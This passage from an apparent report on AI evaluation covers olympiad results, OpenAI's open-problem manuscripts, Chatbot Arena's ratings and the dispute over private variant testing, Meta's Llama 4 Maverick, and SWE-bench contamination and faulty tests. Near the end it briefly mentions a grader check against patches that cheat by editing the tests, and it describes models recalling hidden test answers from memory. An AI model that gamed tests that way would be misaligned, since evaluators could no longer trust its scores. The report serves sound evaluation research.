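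A medal also doesn't show how many attempts the model made, and neither does the final paper. As with pass@k, many attempts can make an unreliable model look reliable. A model that makes many attempts needs some way to pick out the correct proof, which is a different skill from solving the problem on the first attempt.

People can also help a model before the exam. Google trained its 2025 model further on mathematical reasoning, gave it a collection of high-quality solutions to other problems and added general hints about olympiad problems to its instructions. None of this broke the rules, and human contestants prepare in similar ways. But OpenAI attributed its own result to general-purpose methods, so their equal scores of 35 points may reflect quite different amounts of specialised preparation.

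Anthropic disclosed much more about its unofficial test in 2026. Opus 5 worked without tools and could write at most 256,000 tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. It produced four independent solutions to each problem, and a panel of three AI models judged all 24 correct. Human experts then marked one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each full marks. Anthropic also disclosed that the model had reached the token limit on one solution and had to try again at a lower effort setting.

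Anthropic ran the test itself, and two of the three AI judges were its own models. But 24 correct solutions out of 24 are better evidence of reliability than a single perfect paper, and because the solutions were chosen in advance, Anthropic could not pick the best ones to show the experts. In these respects the unofficial result is more informative than Google's official one from 2025.

### The 722 manuscripts

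Unsolved problems offer a way past the ceiling. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model that solve or make progress on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), another result lowers the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n tables of numbers from the previous record of about n^2.37 to about n^2.25.

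An olympiad score could not have revealed this ability, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, got full marks in July and the internal model could at best have matched it. Contamination is also less of a worry, because a model cannot memorise a proof that does not exist, though it can find one that experts have overlooked. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing solutions that the keeper of the list had not known about.

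The manuscripts are harder to check than an olympiad paper. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that one day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of them, because one had a sign error and the other two relied on that paper, and revised 14 more. At first, 127 of the 372 results came with code that lets a computer check the proof. By late November, about 42% did, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Outsiders can rely on those proofs without trusting OpenAI, but the rest need expert readers, and many of the papers are over 100 pages long.

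A correct proof also doesn't show how the model arrived at it. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, and that an average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. But it did not publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem, as Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland argued that people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until they can use the model themselves. Outsiders know no more about these points than they did for the 2025 medals.

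### Successes without the failures

OpenAI said it had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but this isn't the model's success rate on open problems, because some of the 372 results are partial progress and the model may have solved other problems that OpenAI thought too minor to publish. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published only the manuscripts it considered significant enough.

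A list of the failures would be more useful than the percentage. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not said which problems the model failed to solve. If a list showed that it failed on most problems in geometry but few in algebra, for example, outsiders would learn where it is weak. Sutherland has called on OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems too. Because some of the questions are so specialised, some mathematicians suspect that the model posed them itself, which would mean that it partly chose the 4,000 problems. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this.

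An outside list can supply some of the missing context. Thezvi reports that the release covered 90 of the top 500 open problems in a ranking called Proof of Atlas. OpenAI therefore published results on at least 18% of that list, whatever else it tried in private. This figure depends on the quality of the ranking, but OpenAI cannot inflate it by choosing what to publish.

The release is also a poor basis for comparing developers. No competitor has published results on the same 4,000 problems, and once a solution is public, solving the problem again proves much less. A user quoted by thezvi said agents running on released models from OpenAI and Anthropic had already solved some of the problems. Without a systematic test, nobody can say how many of the 372 results needed the internal model.

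A developer can also choose when to reveal a result. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Outsiders can learn little about the model from the proof until it is released, though there may be good reasons to check such a long proof first.

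Open problems show how much a developer's best system can do better than contests, but they are less useful for measuring its reliability or comparing developers. A proof of a famous conjecture is strong evidence of ability, even if many attempts failed first. A contest gives every entrant the same problems and counts the failures, but the best models have already surpassed the difficulty of those problems.

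### Research problems chosen by outsiders

Some mathematicians have tried to combine the two. In February 2026, eleven of them set a challenge called First Proof, which gave entrants one week to solve ten research problems from the mathematicians' own unpublished work. As with the targets in CASP, no entrant could have seen the answers. OpenAI tried all ten problems with an internal model, according to its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first claimed six solutions and then withdrew one, as eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports. Five out of ten is much less spectacular than 372 open problems, but the score includes the failures and left plenty of room for a stronger model to do better.

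Ten problems are still too few to measure small differences, and the organisers can use each set only once. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a longer-lasting alternative, a collection of unsolved problems that an editorial board of mathematicians helps sort by significance. A developer can try these in private and not report failures, but it cannot choose which problems are listed.

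## Chatbot Arena: ranking models by users' votes

Most requests to a chatbot, such as drafting an awkward email, have no correct answer to check a response against. Chatbot Arena, a website that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, lets users vote for the better of two answers. The company behind it was called LMArena in 2025 and is now called Arena. On 18 November 2026, the site's text ranking covered 422 models and drew on 9,191,536 votes, according to Arena (2026).

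Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people now judge investments worth billions of dollars by Chatbot Arena scores. The ranking has also shown outsiders early signs of a developer's progress. The Logic reported that DeepSeek's models began climbing the ranking a few days before their performance set off a stock market panic in January 2025.

### From votes to ratings

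A user types a prompt, and the site sends it to two models without naming them. The user reads both answers and votes for one or declares a tie. Arena calls each comparison a battle.

A simple percentage of battles won would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also ranks players in sports and online games. It gives each model a rating R, and sets the chance that model A beats model B at:

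P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Arena publishes the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 20 points raises the chance to 53%, and a lead of 100 points raises it to 64%, so a model loses more than a third of its battles against an opponent rated 100 points lower. The formula that converts rating gaps into these chances has the same form as the one CAISI uses to combine benchmarks, with an opponent in place of a task. However, a rating gap only predicts how users will vote, and doesn't measure the difference in ability between two models.

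The method can also compare models that have never been paired in a battle. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should win 76% of its battles with C. This inference can be wrong if the models share too few opponents, if users' prompts change over time, or if the votes behind a rating are a biased selection.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues argued that the ranking had all of these problems and that the problems mostly helped a few large companies. Their data covered about 2 million battles between January 2024 and April 2025, with 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a Canadian developer whose models compete on the site. They disclose this, and say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than its competitors.

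Their best-known finding is that a developer could privately test several unreleased variants of a model under code names, see how each one scored, and publish only the best. To count these variants, the researchers collected battles from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all tested shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. They found none from academic laboratories. The counts are approximate because models sometimes name the wrong maker. They also exclude Arena's specialised rankings, and the researchers found another 16 variants from Meta on the ranking for images.

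Some models also appeared much more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of all battles. The highest figure for any model from Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%.

A model that appears in more battles gets a more precise rating, and its developer also gets more data. A developer that runs its own model for the site sees every prompt the model receives. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. The prompts are useful because some of them recur. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A developer can therefore use one month's prompts to prepare for part of the next month's test, even though Arena has no fixed set of questions that could leak.

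To find out how much such data might help, the researchers gave three copies of a small Cohere model the same amount of training but varied the share of examples that came from Arena. They compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

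| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while the knowledge score fell slightly. The model had apparently learned to write answers that the judge preferred without learning more facts. The result may not apply to the leading developers, which already have large amounts of conversation data from their own products.

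Finally, the researchers found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, the prompts were changing. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian will stay rated too low if Arena retires it before Russian prompts become common. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking.

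### Picking the best of 27 variants

Private testing can raise a score even when the variants are all equally good. Suppose a developer tests 27 such variants, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. Some variants will score higher because they were lucky in their opponents and voters. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring variant will be rated about 20 points too high.

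A standard error of 10 points is realistic for a short test. In November 2026 the top model on the text ranking had 4,262 votes and a margin of error of ±10 points, or a standard error of about 5. A quarter as many votes, just above Arena's minimum of 1,000 for a rating, would double the standard error to 10.

A model that gained 20 points on an equal opponent would win only 3% more of their battles, but its rank could change a lot. In the ranking for 16–22 November 2026, reproduced in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), 21 points separated first place from fifth.

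Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Cohere could have published the higher score each time.

Votes cast after the release reduce the error, because the winning variant's luck does not carry over to new battles. If its first 1,000 votes put it 20 points too high, adding 1,000 more will reduce the expected excess to about 10 points, and adding 9,000 will reduce it to about 2. If Arena discarded the old votes, the expected excess would disappear at once, but the rating would be less precise until there were enough new votes.

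Fresh votes cannot remove the other benefit of private testing. Variants usually differ in how much users like them, so a developer that tests 27 can choose the most popular. LMArena defended private testing in a post quoted by The Logic, saying it helps developers find the variant "our community likes best". In effect, the developer uses the site for elicitation, and a competitor that tests only one variant may look worse than it could have. Nobody outside Meta and LMArena can say how much Meta gained, because the scores of its 27 variants are private.

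### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, in early April 2025. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), the company's announcement highlighted an Arena score of 1417, which put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o. But Meta stated in the fine print that it had entered an "experimental chat version" optimised for conversation. This was not the model that people could download.

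LMArena then tested the released model. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that it was in 32nd place by 12 April. Meta's advertisement was misleading, but the fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models had similar scores. On the same list, the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's popular Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The released Maverick was a decent model. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* reports that it ranked 15th of 101 at launch on Epoch's general index of capability, which covers a different set of models.

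LMArena also published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version. That version's answers were longer than its opponents', with more formatting and many emoticons. A Beebom reporter who read the battles was baffled that users consistently preferred answers that were often wrong and too wordy (*Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*). This is one reader's impression, without a count of the errors, but anyone can check it against the published battles.

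Meta had not explicitly broken the rules. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference", and promised to change its own policy. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarises a later Financial Times interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

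At the 2025 mathematics olympiad, unreleased models showed that OpenAI and Google could do more than their products suggested, whereas Meta's unreleased model on Chatbot Arena made its product look better than it was. The Arena score did show that Meta could build a chatbot that users liked nearly as much as the best one available. But as Willison told The Verge, the score was worthless to a customer who could not use the model that received it.

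### The reply and the new rules

LMArena disputed much of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, but the two sides disagreed less about the facts than their tone suggested.

The sharpest dispute was over the size of the selection effect. The paper claimed that private testing could raise a score by 100 points or more. LMArena replied that this figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread between variants, and estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation above gives a similar result, since the best of 50 equally good variants scores on average 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 11 points if the standard error is about 5.

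In the revised paper, Singh and colleagues simulate battles, fit ratings to them, and report a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, though a summary box still gives about 100 points for 10 variants. Their simulated variants differ in true strength, so part of the 50-point gain reflects real popularity and would remain if users voted again. LMArena's figure seems a fair estimate of the gain from luck alone.

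LMArena also pointed out that the ratings of Cohere's two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. This is correct, and the revised paper includes the margins. But the overlap does not answer the criticism that a developer can publish the higher of two ratings even when the difference is only noise.

The paper had said that open-source models received less than 9% of the data, while LMArena put the share of open models at 40.9%. Most of this gap arises because the lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the paper's own total to 38.6%.

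LMArena's stronger objection was that the training experiment used 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues note that scores on this test, ArenaHard, have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's human rankings. But that correlation may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena prompts, so the 112% gain is weak evidence of how people would vote.

On fairness, LMArena said that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that Cohere itself had tested nine since January 2025. It said it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. Singh and colleagues reply that only some developers seem to have known they could test several variants. They still want Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants can be tested at once, for example to three.

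Arena has since adopted some of their proposals. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena began giving less weight to common kinds of battles in July 2025, so that frequently shown models would not dominate the calculation. In September 2025 it began marking the scores of models that developers had tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes came in after release. It also keeps a public list of retired models.

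Other rules address the Maverick problem. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a score before general release to promise to release the model within two weeks. The developer must also confirm in writing that the released model will be identical to the tested one. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. Under these rules, Meta's experimental version could have stayed on the ranking only if Meta had released it.

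Arena has not met the main demand. Its policy in late October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants of an unreleased model, with no stated limit except the site's capacity. Developers receive the results privately and may withdraw a variant before its rating has settled. Arena also still gives them data from the conversations. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a new model in first place was the developer's only attempt or the best of thirty.

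Arena has a commercial reason to keep developers happy. It sells detailed evaluations to AI laboratories and other companies, and in June 2026 its annual revenue reached $100 million, according to Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones*. This incentive is a good reason to want the private scores published, though it does not show that Arena favours its customers.

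### Adjusting for style

Arena's "style control" estimates how the ranking would look if all models wrote answers of similar length and formatting. It adds these features to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + β × (style of A − style of B)

β measures how much a feature such as length helps an answer win. The software estimates β and the models' strengths together from the votes. For example, say model A beats model B in 60% of their battles, but A's answers are much longer. If answers that much longer win 57% of battles between equally strong models, length explains most of A's lead. To adjust for length, we divide the odds of 60 to 40 by the odds of 57 to 43. A then has a 53% chance of winning, and its lead shrinks from 70 points to about 21.

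With style control on, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth, still far above the released model's 32nd place. The experimental version's content may also have been better, or voters may have liked things the adjustment does not measure, such as a friendly tone.

The adjustment can also remove real differences in quality. Some answers are longer because they explain more, and users may prefer them for that reason. Style also affects votes differently depending on the task, which is why Arena turned style control off by default in August 2025 for its ranking of models that search the web.

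Arena uses the same method to correct for other biases. In May 2026 it began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles partway through. It found that these users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the model used earlier in the chat, so it added a term for each bias.

### When users cannot judge the answer

The user's preference is the best evidence on matters of taste, such as which of two poems is better. It is a worse measure of ability when the user asks a question to learn the answer, because someone who asks about a drug interaction or a point of tax law usually can't tell which of two confidently worded answers is right.

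If users guess when they can't tell which answer is better, the order of the models will stay the same but the gaps between their ratings will shrink. Suppose expert voters would prefer a new model's answer to an old one's in 75% of battles, which would give it a lead of 191 points. If ordinary users notice the difference on only a fifth of prompts and vote at random on the rest, the new model will win 55% of battles and lead by 35 points. The ratings will not show most of the improvement, however many votes Arena collects.

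If users favor long, confident or flattering answers, the ranking can put models in the wrong order. More votes do not correct this, because they only make the wrong ranking more precise.

The text ranking of November 2026 may have hidden progress in this way. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which had just entered the list, had a rating of 1503, the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which had been on it since February. In the meantime, Anthropic's scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles had risen from below 70% for Opus 4.6 to above 90% for Opus 5. The equal ratings could also have other explanations. Many everyday questions are easy enough for both models to answer well, and Anthropic may have concentrated on skills other than conversation.

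Arena's web development ranking separates models much more than its text ranking does. On the text ranking, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was 39 points behind the leader, which means the leader should win 56% of their battles. On web development, it was 165 points behind a different leader, which should win 72% of battles against it. Users can open a web page and see whether the buttons work, so they are probably better judges of this task. The tasks may also be harder, which would leave more room for models to differ.

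Arena has tried to find prompts from better-informed users. Its Expert ranking, introduced in November 2025, uses only the 5.5% of prompts that seem most specialised, and Arena reports that this ranking separates models more sharply. Someone who can write an expert question is more likely to recognise a good answer, though filtering by prompt cannot confirm what the person knows.

Since June 2026 Arena has also ranked models on longer tasks by what happens during the work, such as whether the user downloads the resulting file, asks the model to try again or corrects it. One of these signals, Steerability, at first measured only how often a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. A model earned no credit for getting things right the first time. Arena found that the newest models needed fewer corrections and that the score did not reflect this, so on 30 September 2026 it began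 counting every turn it could assess.

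## SWE-bench Verified: a coding test that leading developers shared

A computer can check whether software works by running it, so coding tests don't need to rely on users' opinions. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives models real problems from software projects. A cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified, became the standard coding test in developers' announcements. For about a year and a half, outsiders could use it to compare OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same 500 tasks.

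### One task from start to finish

The tasks come from 12 open-source projects written in Python. The projects keep their code in public repositories on GitHub, where users report problems as "issues". Someone then proposes a fix, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user reported that kernS, a function that turns text into a mathematical expression, crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The function used a variable before giving it a value.

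The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the human fix. It edits the files to produce a patch, a set of changes to the code. For this bug, it might give the variable a value earlier or move the line that uses it.

The test software applies the patch and runs two sets of unit tests, small programs that each check one behaviour. The model has no access to these tests. The first set failed before the human fix and passed after it. In this case, the new test runs kernS on the user's input and checks that the result equals 2x/(x−1). The second set passed before and after the human fix, so a failure there means the patch has broken something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one other function scores 0, the same as no patch.

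The SymPy test is fair because it accepts any fix that makes the function work. Some tests in the original SWE-bench were much less fair. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user asked why a function ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required the function to warn that the setting was obsolete, in the exact words the project's programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see.

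### How OpenAI chose the 500 tasks

OpenAI suspected that such tasks made models look worse than they were. In 2024 it worked with SWE-bench's creators and 93 Python programmers to screen 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks. Three programmers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3, or reported another major fault.

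This removed 68.3% of the tasks. The most common complaint was unfair tests, which affected 61.1%. From the roughly 540 tasks that remained, OpenAI kept as many of the longest as possible and drew the rest at random. Even so, the programmers estimated that 196 of the final 500 would take an engineer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. The new tasks were easier on average, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. This suggests the screening removed impossible tasks as well as hard ones.

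### From 33% to 94%

The best score rose quickly at first and then more slowly. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* (2026) lists five results for Anthropic's Claude models over nine months: 72.7%, 74.5%, 77.2%, 80.9% and 81.42%. The last is for Claude Opus 4.6 with a modified prompt, and Anthropic's later tables list that model at 80.8%.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not release to the public. The same table listed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 80.6%. By June Anthropic had reached 95.5% with Claude Mythos 5 and 95% with Claude Fable 5. Vals AI, an outside evaluator, also reports 95% for Fable 5 in *Claude Fable 5* (2026).

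The slowdown is only partly due to scores rising more slowly near the maximum. In the six months to February 2026, the best score from any developer rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, which multiplied the odds of success by 1.4. The step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview multiplied the odds by 3.7. Either progress had really slowed and then sped up, or something in the test was holding scores at around 80%.

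Better test setups also account for some of the rise since 2024. OpenAI noted at the launch that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the software around the model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly after the group upgraded its setup in February 2026 and raised the limits on how much models could write.

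### The audit of faulty tests

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark on 23 February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

OpenAI looked for faulty tests in the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

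The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. In a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the hidden tests import a function named get_annotation. The issue does not include this name, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed because of the other two.

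The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 did not solve reliably, and faulty tasks are more likely to be in that group. OpenAI found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the full 500. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the benchmark was flawed. The 16% could be too low, because OpenAI did not audit the tasks that o3 solved reliably.

If all 82 tasks were impossible to solve from the issue and the code, no model could honestly score above about 84%. This would explain why the best models stalled at around 80%, but it would also make later scores harder to interpret. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, or about 470 tasks, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 even if it solved all the others. It may have remembered the answers, or been good at guessing what a project's programmers would call a new function. The engineers may also have wrongly judged some tasks impossible.

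### The evidence of contamination

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required a new setting called edit_only, which the issue did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included information from later in the project's history, namely that Django had added a setting of that name in about version 4.1.

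OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to draw out details of the human fix. Because GPT-5 had seen the fixes and might have revealed them itself, OpenAI used another AI model to check for this in the strongest cases.

All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks. GPT-5.2 described the exact change in a Django fix from a short hint. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini reproduced the corrected line of code from only a task's identification number. These examples are convincing, but OpenAI did not publish how many tasks were contaminated for each model, so it is unclear which developer gained most, or by how much.

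Anthropic tried to measure the effect on its own scores. A Claude model compared each patch with the human fix and estimated the probability that the patch came from memory. For three versions of SWE-bench, Anthropic then removed every task on which any of the Claude models had produced a suspicious patch and recalculated the scores. At its reference setting, which removed 8–15% of the tasks in each version, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. On Verified, the lead was originally 13.1 points, and at least 9.6 remained.

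This is good evidence that copied patches do not explain most of the improvement. But the check mainly looked for copied code and comments. If a model remembers only that the tests need a function called get_annotation, it can write the rest of the patch itself, and the check may miss it. Anthropic also compared only its own models, so the check doesn't show whether Claude had seen more of the answers than GPT or Gemini had.

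Claude Opus 4.5 held the record when OpenAI withdrew, so the decision was convenient for OpenAI. OpenAI's reasons still look sound, since it exposed contamination in its own model too. But the benchmark became much less useful to outsiders for comparing developers. In Anthropic's tables of April and June 2026, the SWE-bench Verified entries for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are blank.

### Patches that maintainers would reject

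Unit tests can also be too easy to pass. A patch may pass them but be badly written or cause problems in parts of the program they don't cover. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, examined how many passing patches a project would accept.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects: scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written for 95 of the 500 tasks. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches. METR did not tell them the source of any patch.

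The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them at the time. METR used this figure as its baseline, so a model would score 50% if maintainers accepted 34% of its patches. On this adjusted scale, the models scored on average 24 points lower than they did on the automated tests. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the automated tests.

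Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem. Maintainers were somewhat subjective about the final details, but that subjectivity doesn't explain the whole gap. When METR counted any patch that was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests.

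METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The models had one attempt each, while human programmers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. Better prompts might also have fixed many of the style problems. The review was also artificial because the issues were old and the maintainers did not have their usual automated checks. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made the review easier for the models.

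Scores fell by different amounts across models when maintainers, rather than automated tests, judged the code. GPT-5 passed the automated tests about as often as Claude Opus 4, but METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Claude models. METR also estimated how long a task each model could complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need. GPT-5 was slightly ahead of Opus 4 on the automated tests, at 39 minutes to 35, but behind it when maintainers judged, at 2 minutes to 4. These estimates are rough because most of the tasks are of similar length, but they suggest that a developer's rank can depend on whether grading takes style into account.

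The evidence on the speed of progress is much weaker. Scores based on maintainers' decisions rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference was smaller and not statistically significant when METR included only models that had been the best when they were released.

METR also found a little evidence against the idea that overly strict tests are common. Maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid solution. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, because the sample was small and not random, and an overly strict test doesn't change the result if the model's patch is wrong anyway.

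### Four models on two newer tests

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh et al., November 2026) presented a benchmark of 100 tasks by engineers from Toptal, a company with a large network of freelance specialists. Seven models attempted each task five times. Four of them had scored between 71.4% and 72.3% on an earlier benchmark, DeepSWE, but their scores on ExpertCrowd-SWE spanned 34.8 points.

| Model | ExpertCrowd-SWE score | Attempts with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit all five times |
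|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |

DeepSeek's model ranked third on DeepSWE but sixth of seven on SWE-bench Verified. Someone who saw only the DeepSWE results would have thought it was as good at programming as the best American models.

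Vrdoljak and colleagues warn that this is not a controlled comparison, because the two benchmarks use different metrics, test setups and tasks. DeepSWE gives every model the same single command-line tool and grades pass or fail. ExpertCrowd-SWE gives each model the kind of tools its developer trained it to use, and awards partial credit. The comparison therefore cannot show which of these choices caused the difference in scores. Partial credit is not the main reason for the wider spread, however, because the table shows that the four models would still have been 23.6 points apart if ExpertCrowd-SWE had counted only full credit.

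Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra at the top is much less certain. It is not statistically significant, and it depends on how unfinished attempts were handled. Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and repeated any attempt that reached the limit on steps or length, which happened 27 times with Opus 5.5. If they had counted those attempts as zeros, and the repeats were typical of the model, Opus 5.5 would have lost about 3.6 points, its entire lead. The lead also depends on the metric, because Opus 5.5 gets full credit at least once on more tasks, while GPT-6 Astra gets full credit on all five attempts on more tasks.

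### How the design choices affect scores

Benchmark designers first choose where the tasks come from. Old pull requests are plentiful, but their tests check one change and were not meant to judge other solutions. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that also draws on projects' past changes. It then audited that benchmark's 731 public tasks too, and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Toptal's engineers instead wrote new tasks for software they knew well, and could not use any bug that someone had already fixed in public. Writing tasks this way is slow, and although 39 engineers contributed, the final 100 tasks came from only 17 of them.

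Contamination raises scores, and it distorts the ranking if some models have seen more answers than others. The usual remedy is to keep tasks private, and Toptal published 24 of its tasks and withheld the other 76. The models have probably still seen much of the surrounding code, because nearly all the tasks use public projects.

Tests can lower scores by rejecting good solutions or raise them by accepting bad ones, and SWE-Bench Pro has both faults. Human reviewers found tests that missed part of the requested feature in 9.4% of its tasks, while OpenAI's AI-assisted review found them in 4.1%. Overly strict tests do more harm when combined with contamination. An impossible task alone lowers every model's score equally, but a model that remembers what the hidden test requires can pass it from memory.

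Vrdoljak and colleagues checked their graders for both kinds of error before using them. Each grader had to give full marks to the author's solution and none to unchanged code. For 35 tasks, the grader also had to accept a different valid solution, and for 30 it had to reject a patch designed to cheat, for example by editing the tests.

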